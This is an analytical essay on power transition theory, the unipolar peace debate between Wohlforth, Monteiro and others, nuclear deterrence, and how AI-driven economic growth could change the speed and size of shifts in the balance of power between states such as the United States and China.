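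The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks that economic output and the Correlates of War index both exaggerate the power of populous, poor countries, which use most of what they produce to feed, police and protect their own people. He recommends multiplying a country's output by its output per head as a rough measure of net power. This measure helps explain why Britain could defeat China in the Opium Wars even though China's economy was larger.

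Beckley's measure considerably changes the comparison between Britain and Germany. The table below applies it to the output shares that Kugler and Organski published, using approximate populations of 49, 56 and 67 million for Germany and 38, 41 and 46 million for Britain.

| Year | German output as a percentage of British | German net power as a percentage of British |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 81 | 51 |
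| 1900 | 92 | 62 |
| 1913 | 119 | 97 |

By net power (the second column), Germany came within the usual range of parity only after 1900 and had not quite overtaken Britain by 1913. On this measure, war began in 1914 just before Germany overtook Britain, as Organski first expected, whereas the first column puts the war after the overtaking, as in *The War Ledger*. Germany also appears to catch up much faster by net power, which fits an explanation of the war based on the speed of a challenger's rise.

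The choice of measure matters even more for China and the United States. In 2009 China's output was 32 or 62 per cent of American output, depending on how prices are treated. On the net measure it was only about 2 or 9 per cent, because China had more than four times as many people. The Correlates of War index, which gives weight to large populations and heavy industry, already put China past parity with the United States by 2007.

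Net power has its own implausible results. If the Soviet economy peaked at 44 per cent of the size of the American one, its net power was only about 17 per cent of America's. By that standard the United States would have been almost as unrivalled during much of the Cold War as after it, yet it spent those decades in an expensive and dangerous contest. The Soviet government could concentrate a modest surplus on missiles and tank divisions, and measures based on the whole economy do not reflect that choice.

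The statistical findings still have some value. A link between overtaking and war is more credible when it appears with several indices rather than only one. But the dates of particular overtakings are much less certain than the tables imply, so claims that a given war came a few years before or after parity deserve little confidence.

### Nuclear weapons and the peace since 1945

The great powers have not fought a hegemonic war since 1945, though American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. The United States led in output throughout, and from 1949 it had a nuclear-armed rival. Either fact could help explain why no hegemonic war occurred.

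A much older trend could also explain the long interval without a great-power war. Levy (2017) shows in *War and Peace* that wars between great powers have become steadily rarer over the centuries, and also more severe. A long interval without one is therefore less surprising than it would have been in 1700. But it is little assurance that peace will last, since the European great powers also avoided war with one another for the 43 years between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914.

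The case for nuclear deterrence is that no government could gain anything worth the destruction of its own country. In the bargaining models, the prospect of such destruction makes even a rapidly declining state accept worse terms rather than fight. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that a shift of power from the United States to China may be more peaceful than earlier ones. It adds that current military technology favours defence, but does not rule out a large war over Taiwan.

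He and colleagues also point to the end of the Cold War, when the system passed from two great powers to one without a major war. This case is important for theories of preventive war because Soviet leaders knew their country was declining very fast and could have done terrible damage, but chose not to fight for its position. Nuclear deterrence would explain that restraint, although the leaders' own choices may also explain it.

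Kugler and Organski, by contrast, argued in 1989 that nuclear parity is as unstable as any other parity, because a dissatisfied state may expect the other to back down. On their reading, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other because the Soviet Union never caught up. Houweling and Siccama attribute to Organski the stronger claim that nuclear weapons do not deter war. In *The Continuation of History*, Lemke (1997) applied power transition theory to the Soviet collapse and concluded that the collapse had greatly reduced the prospect of major war, as one would expect if the danger came from a strong challenger.

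The Cold War fits this account if power means economic output. It fits less well if power means the ability to destroy the other side, which Kugler and Zagare used to define parity. From about the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other, and the Soviet Union was plainly dissatisfied with the American-led order, yet the two did not go to war in the roughly two decades that followed. This does not refute the theory, which allows deterrence to hold at parity, but it is evidence against the idea that nuclear parity is especially dangerous.

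Houweling and Siccama's second test contains some evidence against Organski's argument. It records three states that were involved in both an overtaking and a war between major powers after 1945: China, Britain and the United States. All three fought in Korea, before China had nuclear weapons. In the next period, from 1966 to 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and China were all involved in an overtaking, all had nuclear weapons, and none fought another major power in a full-scale war. This contrast hints that nuclear weapons may deter such wars, but the later period was only half as long as most of the others.

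Gilpin agreed that deterrence had kept the peace between the superpowers, but he still thought hegemonic war was possible. He argued that a declining state might start a limited war or resort to nuclear blackmail, then lose control of the situation. He also worried that nuclear weapons would spread to desperate governments or terrorists, and that each superpower would fear a technological breakthrough by the other. He cited the anxieties about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan in the 1980s for a missile shield.

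In his view, peace under deterrence depends on governments continuing to choose sensible policies, not just on the existence of the weapons. Each side's confidence depends on having forces that would survive a first strike, and new methods of finding or intercepting missiles could weaken that confidence. A state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would face the same pressure to act early as any other declining state.

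The two explanations of the long peace lead to different forecasts for China. If American preponderance kept the peace, the danger of war should grow as China approaches parity, but if nuclear weapons kept it, the ratio of the two countries' output should matter much less. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy passed that of the United States in the 2010s, and the two countries have not fought. At market exchange rates China is still well behind, so by that measure the forecasts have not yet been tested.

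## Why a large lead might prevent great-power war, and which wars it leaves

Few states have ever been far more powerful than all their rivals, so supporters of the unipolar peace argument have to rely mainly on reasoning about incentives. A government has little reason to start a contest it expects to lose, and a large enough lead might make any contest with the leading state look hopeless. Wohlforth developed this idea in 1999, and much of the later debate concerns whether he was right.

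### Wohlforth's argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. No other state could win a war or a long rivalry against the United States.
2. Other governments know this, so they avoid policies that could succeed only if they defeated it.
3. Matching American power would cost them more than they could expect to gain.
4. Rivalry for leadership of the system therefore ends.

Wohlforth added that the leading state can restrain quarrels among the other powers, because nobody doubts that the side it backs will win. Wohlforth (2012) later conceded that this part of the argument also requires the leader to keep providing security in important regions.

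In a chapter of Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled* (2002), he wrote that the United States was spending only 3 to 4 per cent of its GDP on its military, yet accounted for 55 per cent of military spending by the world's seven most powerful states and 80 per cent of their military research and development. Earlier leaders had been strong either in trade and at sea or on land, but never in both. The naval gap had also grown. British planners in the late nineteenth century wanted a navy as strong as the next two combined. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro finds the American fleet larger than the other 17 ocean-going fleets combined.

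A lead this large should prevent some miscalculations. Fearon showed that rational governments may fight because they disagree about who would win, and such disagreement is less likely when one side is much stronger. But other governments also have to guess whether the leader will fight at all, and they cannot infer that from its strength. According to Monteiro, Saddam Hussein ordered the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 convinced that the United States would not oppose it.

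The claim that matching the leader costs too much is the most original part of the argument, because balance-of-power theorists expect states to match it. Wohlforth replies that coalitions against a leader were hard to form even in Europe, where balance-of-power theory began. By 1811 five coalitions against Napoleon had failed. Russia could still have resisted him but was working with France against Britain, partly because Britain opposed its designs on the Ottoman Empire. The other powers united only after the campaigns in Spain and Russia showed that France was weaker than they had thought.

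Wohlforth gives three general reasons for such failures. Every state benefits from a restored balance whether or not it helped restore it, so each prefers to leave the effort to others. Governments usually worry more about their neighbours than about the balance of the whole system. And a strong alliance limits its members' freedom to pursue their own aims.

Geography makes these obstacles larger for any state that wants to oppose the United States. Oceans separate it from the other great powers, which are crowded together in and around Eurasia. A state there that arms against the United States alarms its neighbours first, and they may arm in response or ask the Americans for protection. Opponents would also have to overturn dominance that the United States already has, whereas Napoleon's enemies were trying to stop him from gaining it.

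Military budgets after the Cold War mostly fit this account. In real terms, Britain, France and Germany spent less in 2000 than in 1995, and Japan spent about the same. China was an exception. Its estimated spending rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, which was still only 8 per cent of what the United States spent. But the lack of opposition could have other causes, such as shared democratic institutions or nuclear deterrence. Wohlforth accepts that several theories explain the calm of the 1990s equally well and that the evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

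### Rank and status

Governments also compete for standing. In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), Wohlforth drew on psychology and sociology to argue that this competition is fiercest when the major powers are about equal. Each can then plausibly claim to outrank the others and resents them for disagreeing. If one state is far ahead, the ranking is clear and states have less to fight about. A return to several equal powers would therefore raise the risk of war even among states with few material reasons to fight.

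The 2002 chapter explains why the lead should be broad as well as large. States that want status emphasise whatever kind of power they have most of. If the leader were strong only at sea, a rival with a large army could claim that armies mattered more. Rivals can't make that kind of claim against a leader that is ahead in everything.

Britain and Germany before 1914 are a plausible example of status competition between near equals. Christopher Layne, a long-standing critic of American dominance, discusses them in a roundtable on Monteiro's book by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015). Neither country threatened the other's survival, but German leaders wanted a battle fleet partly because they thought a true great power should have one. The fleet also had military uses, so the example cannot settle the matter. Wohlforth himself says states pursue status together with other aims in very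 complex ways, so a conclusive test may be impossible.

A clear lead settles only which state is strongest, so the powers below the leader may still be close in strength and quarrel over second place. Greve and Levy's work on Japan also suggests that a rising state may resent ranking low even when everyone can see why it does.

### Whether peace follows

If major wars can happen without parity, a large lead makes the leader safer but not completely safe. If the chance of war were 1 per cent a year at parity and 0.2 per cent a year under a large lead, the chance of at least one war over 50 years would be about 40 per cent at parity and 10 per cent under the large lead. That would be a great improvement, but a 10 per cent chance of war between nuclear powers would still be alarming.

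Nobody has shown that war between major powers requires parity, and about half the warring pairs in Houweling and Siccama's data were unequal in power. Wohlforth's argument relies instead on the assumption that governments avoid contests they cannot win. If they do, a large lead would discourage war regardless of how likely war is at parity.

Governments do sometimes attack states they know are much stronger. Monteiro cites Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and the attack by Egypt and Syria on Israel in 1973, in which the attackers knew they were much weaker but found the existing situation unacceptable. He uses these examples to explain the behaviour of minor powers, but his own list of great powers includes Japan in 1941, so at least one great power has knowingly attacked a far stronger one.

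Defenders of Wohlforth can fairly reply that American power was less complete in 1941 than after 1991, and that Japan had allies and the United States had other enemies. But Japan's decision still shows that the argument leaves out how a government compares war with the future it expects if it does not fight. If that future looks bad enough, the government may accept poor odds.

A weaker state may also want much less than victory over the leader. In the 2015 roundtable, the political scientist Michael Beckley cites Avery Goldstein's finding that Chinese leaders apparently believe nuclear deterrence makes it safe to use conventional force. On this view, China has invested in forces that could strike first and win a short war near its own coast. This plan depends on the United States deciding that the area is not worth a larger war, so China could adopt it without expecting to win a long rivalry.

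### Six kinds of war

To work out which wars unipolarity prevents, Monteiro divides the other states into two groups. Major powers would have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if the leader attacked them. He includes every nuclear-armed state except the United States, so North Korea is in the same group as China. Minor powers, including rich ones such as Japan, could not defend themselves against the leader on their own. Counting the leader as a third group, there are six possible pairings.

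| War between | Wohlforth (1999) | Monteiro (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Two great powers | Impossible, because there is only one | Impossible |
| The leader and a major power | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The leader and a minor power | Unlikely, because minor powers side with the leader | Likely if the leader stays involved abroad |
| Two major powers | Unlikely while the leader is involved | Likelier if the leader withdraws |
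| A major and a minor power | Possible, especially if the leader has no close ties to the minor power | Likelier if the leader withdraws or is busy elsewhere |
| Two minor powers | Possible | Likelier if the leader withdraws or is busy elsewhere |

The top row of the table is true by definition, so the first claim about the effects of power concerns the leader and the major powers. This claim is also partly true by definition, because Monteiro defines major powers by their ability to deter the leader from attacking them. The definition does not explain why major powers would not attack the leader or its allies. Nuclear weapons may be a more important reason for that than the American lead.

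Monteiro also treats any serious military competition between the leader and another state as a sign that unipolarity is ending. This definition is reasonable, but it protects the theory from the evidence that would count most against it. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, a defender of the theory could say that the world must already have become bipolar. To avoid this, scholars would have to say whether the system is unipolar before they know whether there will be a war.

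Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits the fifth row. Wohlforth had warned in 1999 that his argument applied less strongly to quarrels between a strong state and a weaker one without close ties to the leading state. Ukraine had American support but no alliance treaty. The invasion therefore does not contradict his theory, but it shows how large the wars outside the theory's scope can be.

### How large a lead is enough

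Wohlforth's chapter in Ikenberry's edited volume describes a threshold beyond which opposing the leader becomes too costly for the other powers. He puts no number on it because it depends on where the states are. A leader surrounded by the other great powers needs a bigger lead than one across an ocean from them. He thinks Napoleon's France passed the threshold for a few years with a much smaller share of Europe's resources than the United States had of the world's. If so, the United States could lose a good deal of its lead and still be safe from a hostile coalition.

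Explaining the lack of opposition to a leader by saying it has passed the threshold is circular, because the best evidence that it has passed the threshold is that nobody opposes it. France lost its position quickly once other governments changed their estimate of its strength, which suggests that a lead may protect a state only while others believe in it.

The American lead after 1991 was exceptional mainly because the Soviet Union had collapsed. A standard index of how unevenly resources are divided among the great powers reached its peacetime peak around 1948–52, when there were two superpowers. By 2000 the second-rank powers were stronger relative to the United States than they had been relative to the two superpowers in those years.

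The size of the lead needed also depends on what it is meant to prevent. A state can be too weak to replace the leader worldwide but strong enough to fight it in one region. Wohlforth's threshold concerns worldwide opposition, so passing it does not show that the leader would win in every region or that every rival would expect it to. The theory would also stop applying if the lead became too large. If the United States could destroy all its rivals' nuclear forces in a first strike, Monteiro would expect it to control the other states, and he would no longer call the system unipolar.

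The unipolar peace argument also requires a large lead that governments do not expect to disappear suddenly, since a fast-shrinking lead can itself cause a war. Wohlforth argued in 2002 that the United States could probably decline for decades without losing its role, and in the bargaining models a decline that slow need not be dangerous.

A rival that expects to grow also has a good reason to avoid a fight now, which may explain some of the peace when one state has a large lead. But that reason disappears if its growth stalls, or if the rival comes to think the leader will never let it catch up.

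### Why the leader may fight weak states

Monteiro's main objection is that the lack of a second great power endangers weaker states. During the Cold War, a government that feared one superpower could seek protection from the other, but under unipolarity it has no such protector. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that Iraq no longer had a patron and said that with Soviet support "none of this would have happened".

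According to Monteiro, a defiant government in this position has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons. The leader has an equally strong reason to stop it, because a nuclear-armed state is almost impossible to coerce or overthrow. A commitment problem makes a peaceful settlement difficult, because the weak state cannot credibly promise never to arm and the leader cannot credibly promise never to attack.

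War can also start when a weak state tests how much change the leader will tolerate, as Iraq did in Kuwait and Serbia did in Kosovo in 1999. Serbia misjudged American tolerance of ethnic violence. It hoped that Russia would help, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

These examples come from the 1990s, when the United States was mostly defending the existing order. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, it tried to change the order in the Middle East, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq to install a friendlier government and end a suspected weapons programme. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the United States that their country had nuclear weapons. In Monteiro's view, each war of this kind gives other defiant states more reason to arm.

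If the leader withdrew from other regions, it would fight fewer wars, but the states there would have to deal with their rivals alone. Monteiro adds that a partial withdrawal might be the worst choice, because weak states would still fear the leader while others lost its protection. The United States has not withdrawn from the world since 1989, so this part of the theory is untested. The closest evidence is the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, which began in May 1999 while the United States was busy with the war in Kosovo. But Pakistan had planned the operation years earlier, so the timing may be a coincidence. The war ended after President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, which is what Wohlforth would expect of an engaged leader.

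Beckley doubts that unipolarity causes these problems. Every state on Monteiro's list of defiant powers began its nuclear programme under bipolarity, usually because of local enemies, and no country started a new one between 1991 and 2015. He also argues that a leading state without a rival has less reason to care what happens in distant places. During the Cold War, each superpower treated a small state's defiance as a test of its credibility against the other.

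The argument about reduced interest is hard to reconcile with the four wars the United States fought against weaker states between 1991 and 2003. But Beckley's point about nuclear programmes is strong, and Afghanistan, the longest of the four wars, does not fit Monteiro's account well. The United States intervened there after attacks by al-Qaeda, a terrorist group, and Wohlforth finds it hard to connect Monteiro's reasoning to that case. A shortage of great-power allies does not explain why the war began, though it may help explain why no strong state came to the Taliban's aid.

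### What the war counts show

Monteiro supports his case with figures from the Correlates of War data on wars between states. The last column of the table gives the share of great-power years spent at war. Each year is counted once for every great power, so 1900, with eight great powers, counts eight times and 2000 counts once.

| Period | Calendar years | Wars involving a great power | Average years per war | Great-power years at war |
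|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | 130 | 33 | 3.9 | 18% |
| Bipolarity, 1946–89 | 44 | 3 | 14.7 | 16% |
| Unipolarity, 1990–2011 | 22 | 4 | 5.5 | 59% |

Measured by great-power years, unipolarity looks more than three times as warlike as either multipolarity or bipolarity. Wohlforth objects that this results from counting the United States as the only great power after 1990, and calls the measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". The recount by calendar year partly supports him, since wars involving a great power were less frequent under unipolarity than under multipolarity, but still more than twice as frequent as under bipolarity.

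How often at least one great power is at war depends on how many there are, as well as on how often each one fights. If six great powers were each at war in 18 per cent of years, independently of the rest, at least one would be at war in about 70 per cent of years. Great powers often fight in the same wars, so the true figure for the multipolar period is probably lower. Even so, the world could have seen a great power at war more often before 1945 than after 1990.

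The contrast with the Cold War remains however many great powers we count. The two superpowers together spent 14 great-power years at war, so the United States was at war in at most 14 of the 44 calendar years, or 32 per cent. After 1990, with its rival gone, it was at war 59 per cent of the time by the same measure.

Most of the increase comes from two long wars. Afghanistan accounts for 11 of the 13 years in which the United States was at war, and Iraq for eight, all of which overlap with Afghanistan. Wohlforth points out that both soon turned from wars between states into campaigns against insurgents, fought with the consent of new governments. If they counted as interstate wars only in the years they began, the United States would have been in an interstate war for four of the 22 years, or 18 per cent, the same as the average great power under multipolarity. Monteiro could answer that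 the campaigns would not have happened without the invasions, and that soldiers die in both kinds of war.

The counts are also too small for us to be sure that unipolarity was more warlike than bipolarity, even leaving aside everything else that changed between the two periods. If the risk of a new war had been the same in every year from 1946 to 2011, at least four of the seven wars would still have fallen in the last 22 years by chance about 17 per cent of the time.

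Wohlforth prefers to measure peace for the whole world. In 2012 he wrote that by the number of wars, the number of deaths and the chance that a person would die in organised violence, the world was in its most peaceful period since the modern state system began. These measures are better for judging how peaceful a system is because they do not depend on which states count as great powers. But they cannot show that unipolarity caused the peace. Monteiro notes that wars may have become less deadly partly because the United States built an expensive military designed to limit casualties. The spread of democracy and nuclear weapons could also have contributed.

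Monteiro's figures measure how often the most powerful state fights, and Wohlforth's measure how dangerous the world is for everyone, so the two scholars are largely answering different questions. A system could be unusually safe for most people while its most powerful state was often at war, as seems to have been true in the period up to 2011. That period provides little evidence of how dangerous a war with a nuclear-armed major power would be, since none occurred.

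### Whether the lead can last

Waltz thought the peace of the 1990s would not last because he expected American dominance to end. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that other states worry about a dominant power even when it behaves with restraint, because they cannot be sure it will stay restrained. They would therefore eventually restore a balance of power, although the theory could not predict when. In 1993, Waltz had expected Japan and Germany to become ordinary great powers, and Layne had predicted that new great powers would rise.

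A forecast without a date is hard to refute, but the early guesses about who would challenge the United States were wrong, and not only those about Japan and Germany. Charles Kupchan, in the Ikenberry volume, expected Europe to become a new centre of power and thought neither China's economy nor its military was world-class. He put Chinese GDP in 1999 at less than a twelfth of the American figure, but by 2009 it was about a third.

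Wohlforth's own forecast has not held up well either. In 1999 he wrote that no state was likely to be able to match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power "for many decades". Adjusted for price differences between countries, China's economy overtook the American one in less than two decades. The forecast has been more accurate for economic size at market exchange rates and for most kinds of military power.

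Layne did not think the absence of a new great power proved Waltz wrong. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he argued that supporters of American primacy mistook the lack of a new balance for the lack of any attempt to create one. States could pursue "leash-slipping", acquiring the means to act without American support, which might end unipolarity even if nobody formed a hostile alliance. In *The US–Chinese Power Shift and the End of the Pax Americana* (2018), he treated China's rise and American decline as the central geopolitical issue of the day.

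Brooks and Wohlforth complained in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) that critics had changed the definition of unipolarity. The term had originally meant a system with a single pole, but commentators had begun to expect the leader to get its way everywhere. Samuel Huntington, for example, thought that the leader of a truly unipolar world could settle every important international issue alone, a standard that no past great power would have met.

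In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth accept that the United States has become less dominant over the previous 20 years and that some measures no longer show its advantage. They argue that, by the right measures, it is still "safely above China and far, far above every other country".

A reply in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) argues that a pole needs equipment that is plentiful and good enough to affect major international decisions, but does not need the best technology. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s but now makes many of the chips the world economy depends on. The Cato Institute rejoinder goes further and argues that unipolarity has ended by Brooks and Wohlforth's own preferred indicators. Lind agreed in 2024 that it had ended, and by 2026 He, Wivel and colleagues were discussing a shift of power to China.

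Monteiro took a position between the two camps. *Theory of Unipolar Politics* argues that a lead in military power can last in a nuclear world because a state with a secure nuclear arsenal does not need to match the leader to survive. Whether it tries anyway depends on how the leader treats it. If the leader tries to hold back a rising state's economy or extend its own military dominance in that state's region, the rising state has a reason to spend more of its wealth on arms. Monteiro therefore recommends that the United States defend the existing order but make room for rivals to grow. He admits that this policy would involve the United States in frequent small wars and might let other economies overtake its own.

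In the 2015 roundtable, Layne replies that states want survival first, but once they are safe they pursue wealth, influence and status, which can lead to dangerous rivalries. Beckley adds that China's military budget had grown by 170 per cent in ten years. Monteiro was reassured that it stayed at about 2 per cent of GDP, but a constant share of a fast-growing economy buys a fast-growing military. In the late nineteenth century, the United States pushed other great powers out of the western hemisphere while spending only about 1 per cent of its GDP on defence.

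The unipolar peace argument can fail in Asia even if Brooks and Wohlforth are right that the world is still unipolar. They compare the total power of the United States and China. A government considering a war over Taiwan would instead compare the forces each side could bring to the western Pacific and the losses each would accept. The United States has commitments in several regions, while China can concentrate on its own. Chinese leaders could therefore decide that their chances of winning there were good long before China matched the United States worldwide.

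## How AI could change the growth rates behind the balance of power

How soon a challenger overtakes the leading state depends on how far behind it starts and how much faster it grows. If both countries grow at steady rates,

Years to overtaking = ln(*L*/*C*) / (*c* − *l*)

*L* and *C* are the power of the leading state and the challenger, *l* and *c* are their growth rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 30 per cent adds 35 per cent in a year. The table applies the formula to a challenger that starts with 65 per cent of the leader's power. The last column gives the time the two states spend at rough parity, which starts when the challenger has 80 per cent of the leader's power and ends when the old leader has 80 per cent of the challenger's.

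| Challenger's advantage in growth (points a year) | Years until it reaches 80 per cent | Years until it overtakes | Years at rough parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Between 1890 and 1913, Germany's economy grew only about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than Britain's. With that advantage, a challenger starting at 65 per cent of the leader's size would need about 26 years to catch up. With an advantage of 30 points, it would overtake the leader in less time than most governments need to build a warship.

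Faster growth also shortens the time that two states spend near parity. This makes an overtaking safer if parity itself is the danger, because the two governments have fewer years to fight over their rank, but more dangerous if the danger comes from the speed of the shift, as Fogg's results and the bargaining models suggest.

### When a short lag becomes a large lead

AI might raise growth in both countries, but in one sooner than the other. Suppose two countries of equal size follow the same growth path, with the challenger always a fixed time behind. The leader's power is then *e*^(growth rate × lag) times the challenger's, where *e* is about 2.72. With a lag of one year, the leader has 1.03 times the challenger's power if both grow at 3 per cent, 1.35 times at 30 per cent and 2.7 times at 100 per cent. The next table gives the challenger's power as a percentage of the leader's.

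| Growth in both countries | Four-month lag | Nine-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| 30% a year | 90 | 80 | 74 |
| 100% a year | 72 | 47 | 37 |

At 3 per cent growth a year, a challenger can be seven years behind the leading state and still be within the usual limit of parity. At 30 per cent, it reaches that limit when it is nine months behind, and at 100 per cent, when it is less than three months behind.

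A lead of this kind lasts only as long as the fast growth. Suppose the leader's annual growth rises from 3 to 30 per cent one year before the challenger's does. Its lead grows from 3 to 35 per cent during that year and then stays the same while both countries grow at 30 per cent. When the leader slows down again, the challenger grows at 30 per cent for one more year and returns to 97 per cent of the leader's power. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader would have to use its lead while it had one, for example to build armed forces that the challenger could not match later.

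The lag may also change. The lead depends only on the growth rate multiplied by the lag, so if AI sped up copying as much as everything else, a tenfold rise in growth would cut a one-year lag to about five weeks and the challenger would stay at 97 per cent. Some delays would be hard to shorten, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and governments can keep chips from a rival, but ideas for better software spread much faster.

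### What AI would change in Organski's theory

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits AI because it already treats power as the result of demographic, economic and political capacity, all of which AI affects. The paper's argument is conceptual, but simple examples using Organski's categories show how large the effects could be.

AI could restart fast growth in a mature country, which Organski's three stages do not cover. Suppose the leading state grows at 2 per cent a year and a challenger with 65 per cent of its power grows at 5 per cent. The challenger overtakes the leader in about 14 years. If AI raises the leader's growth to 8 per cent and leaves the challenger's unchanged, the challenger falls to 48 per cent of the leader's power within ten years. AI could also produce new latecomers after every country has industrialised.

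Machine labour would also weaken the link between population and power. If a leading state has 100 million people and its rival has 400 million, AI systems that did the work of 300 million people would cancel the rival's advantage in numbers, provided the rival had no such systems. A small country with enough chips and electricity might become a challenger, which Organski's formula rules out. Computing power would then be a better guide to future strength than population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, but according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent.

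But population would probably still matter a good deal. *The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) simulates the world economy to 2100 with a model of 17 regions in which each country decides every year whether to adopt its most advanced automation technology. The table gives three of the results as shares of world output.

| Assumptions | United States in 2100 | China in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
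| UN population forecast of 2017 | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| UN population forecast of 2024 | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| Forecast of 2024 with transformative AI | 25.3% | 16.9% |

In the transformative case, the share of income that goes to capital grows ten times as fast as it has recently. This lowers China's output from 103 to 67 per cent of America's. The UN's lower forecast of Chinese births has a larger effect, having already reduced the figure from 229 to 103 per cent. Without immigration, the American share in the middle row would fall to 9.2 per cent. The results also depend on the model's calibration, which keeps American technology ahead of China's throughout the century. A model in which China took the technological lead could give a very different ranking.

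### The case for explosive growth

Some economists take seriously the possibility that AI could make world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called such growth explosive. The argument is that for most of history, a richer world could feed more people, more people had more new ideas, and those ideas made the world richer still, so growth sped up over the centuries. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI might restore it, because a country can spend extra output on more machine workers as fast as it can build them.

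In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

A very simple model gives an idea of what explosive growth would require. If machines do all the work, output depends only on the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Then

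Growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Rich countries have capital worth very roughly three times their yearly output. Suppose such a country invests 25 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year. Its growth rate is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3 per cent, which is an ordinary rate. If each unit of capital produced its own value in output every year, the same investment would give growth of 20 per cent, and investing 40 per cent of output would give 35 per cent. So replacing all human workers is not enough to produce fast growth. The machines, and the factories and power stations they depend on, also have to produce output equal to their own value quickly.

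Growth could speed up further if AI did the research that improves the machines, provided that research effort grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. There are early signs of faster research inside AI companies. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was developing its systems about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if AI research has sped up, much more would have to change before the economy grew faster.

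### Bottlenecks and the growth measured so far

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, makes the main counter-argument, which is that a few hard tasks can limit growth in the whole economy. Suppose all production needs ten kinds of task in fixed proportions, and each kind occupies a tenth of the workforce. If AI takes over eight of them at no cost and all the workers move to the other two, output rises fivefold. It then stops rising, however good AI becomes at the eight tasks, until someone finds a more productive way to do the other two. Such tasks might include physical work, scientific experiments that take a fixed time, or decisions that the law reserves for people.

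This limits how far output can rise but not how fast it rises. A fivefold increase over 20 years is growth of about 8 per cent a year, while the same increase over five years is about 38 per cent a year. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI with industrialisation, which came in waves over decades and was revolutionary because of the eventual size of the change. If AI follows that pattern, growth closer to 8 per cent is more likely.

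The balance of power could shift a lot without explosive growth. A country that grows 3 percentage points faster than its rival for ten years raises its relative power by 35 per cent, the same gain it would get from a one-year lead when both are growing at 30 per cent a year.

The measured effects are still far smaller than that, even in the United States. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year adds that much in about five weeks. The effect is small because imports account for about three quarters of the extra investment. The boom and the accompanying rise in share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent. These gains come from extra spending and could disappear if the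 boom ends. A lasting advantage would have to come from higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

Other economists have reached similar conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, points out that if AI is behind the improvement, the industries that use it most should show the largest gains, but they do not.

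These findings are good evidence that AI had not yet changed the balance of power through American output. They are weak evidence about the next decade because Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Slow adoption is central to Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, one useful in most industries, brings power to the country that spreads it through its economy, whichever country invented it. *The Next Phase Of Power Transitions* (2025), on Frank Diana's blog, contrasts this with the "leading sector" theory, in which power comes from dominating the most important new industries.

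In one of Ding's main cases, Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. American firms had spread machine tools and standardised parts through many kinds of manufacturing, and the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. Ding expects AI to reward a similarly broad base of skills, which he considers more important than a few brilliant laboratories.

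When growth is moderate, adopting AI quickly can matter much more than starting a few months early. Suppose AI can eventually raise any country's output by 50 per cent. If one country takes ten years to adopt it fully and another takes 20, the first leads by 22 per cent after ten years. If both take ten years but one starts four months earlier, its lead never exceeds about 1.4 per cent. Governments might therefore gain more power from training workers and reforming businesses than from winning a race between laboratories by a few months. Segal says that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope this is true.

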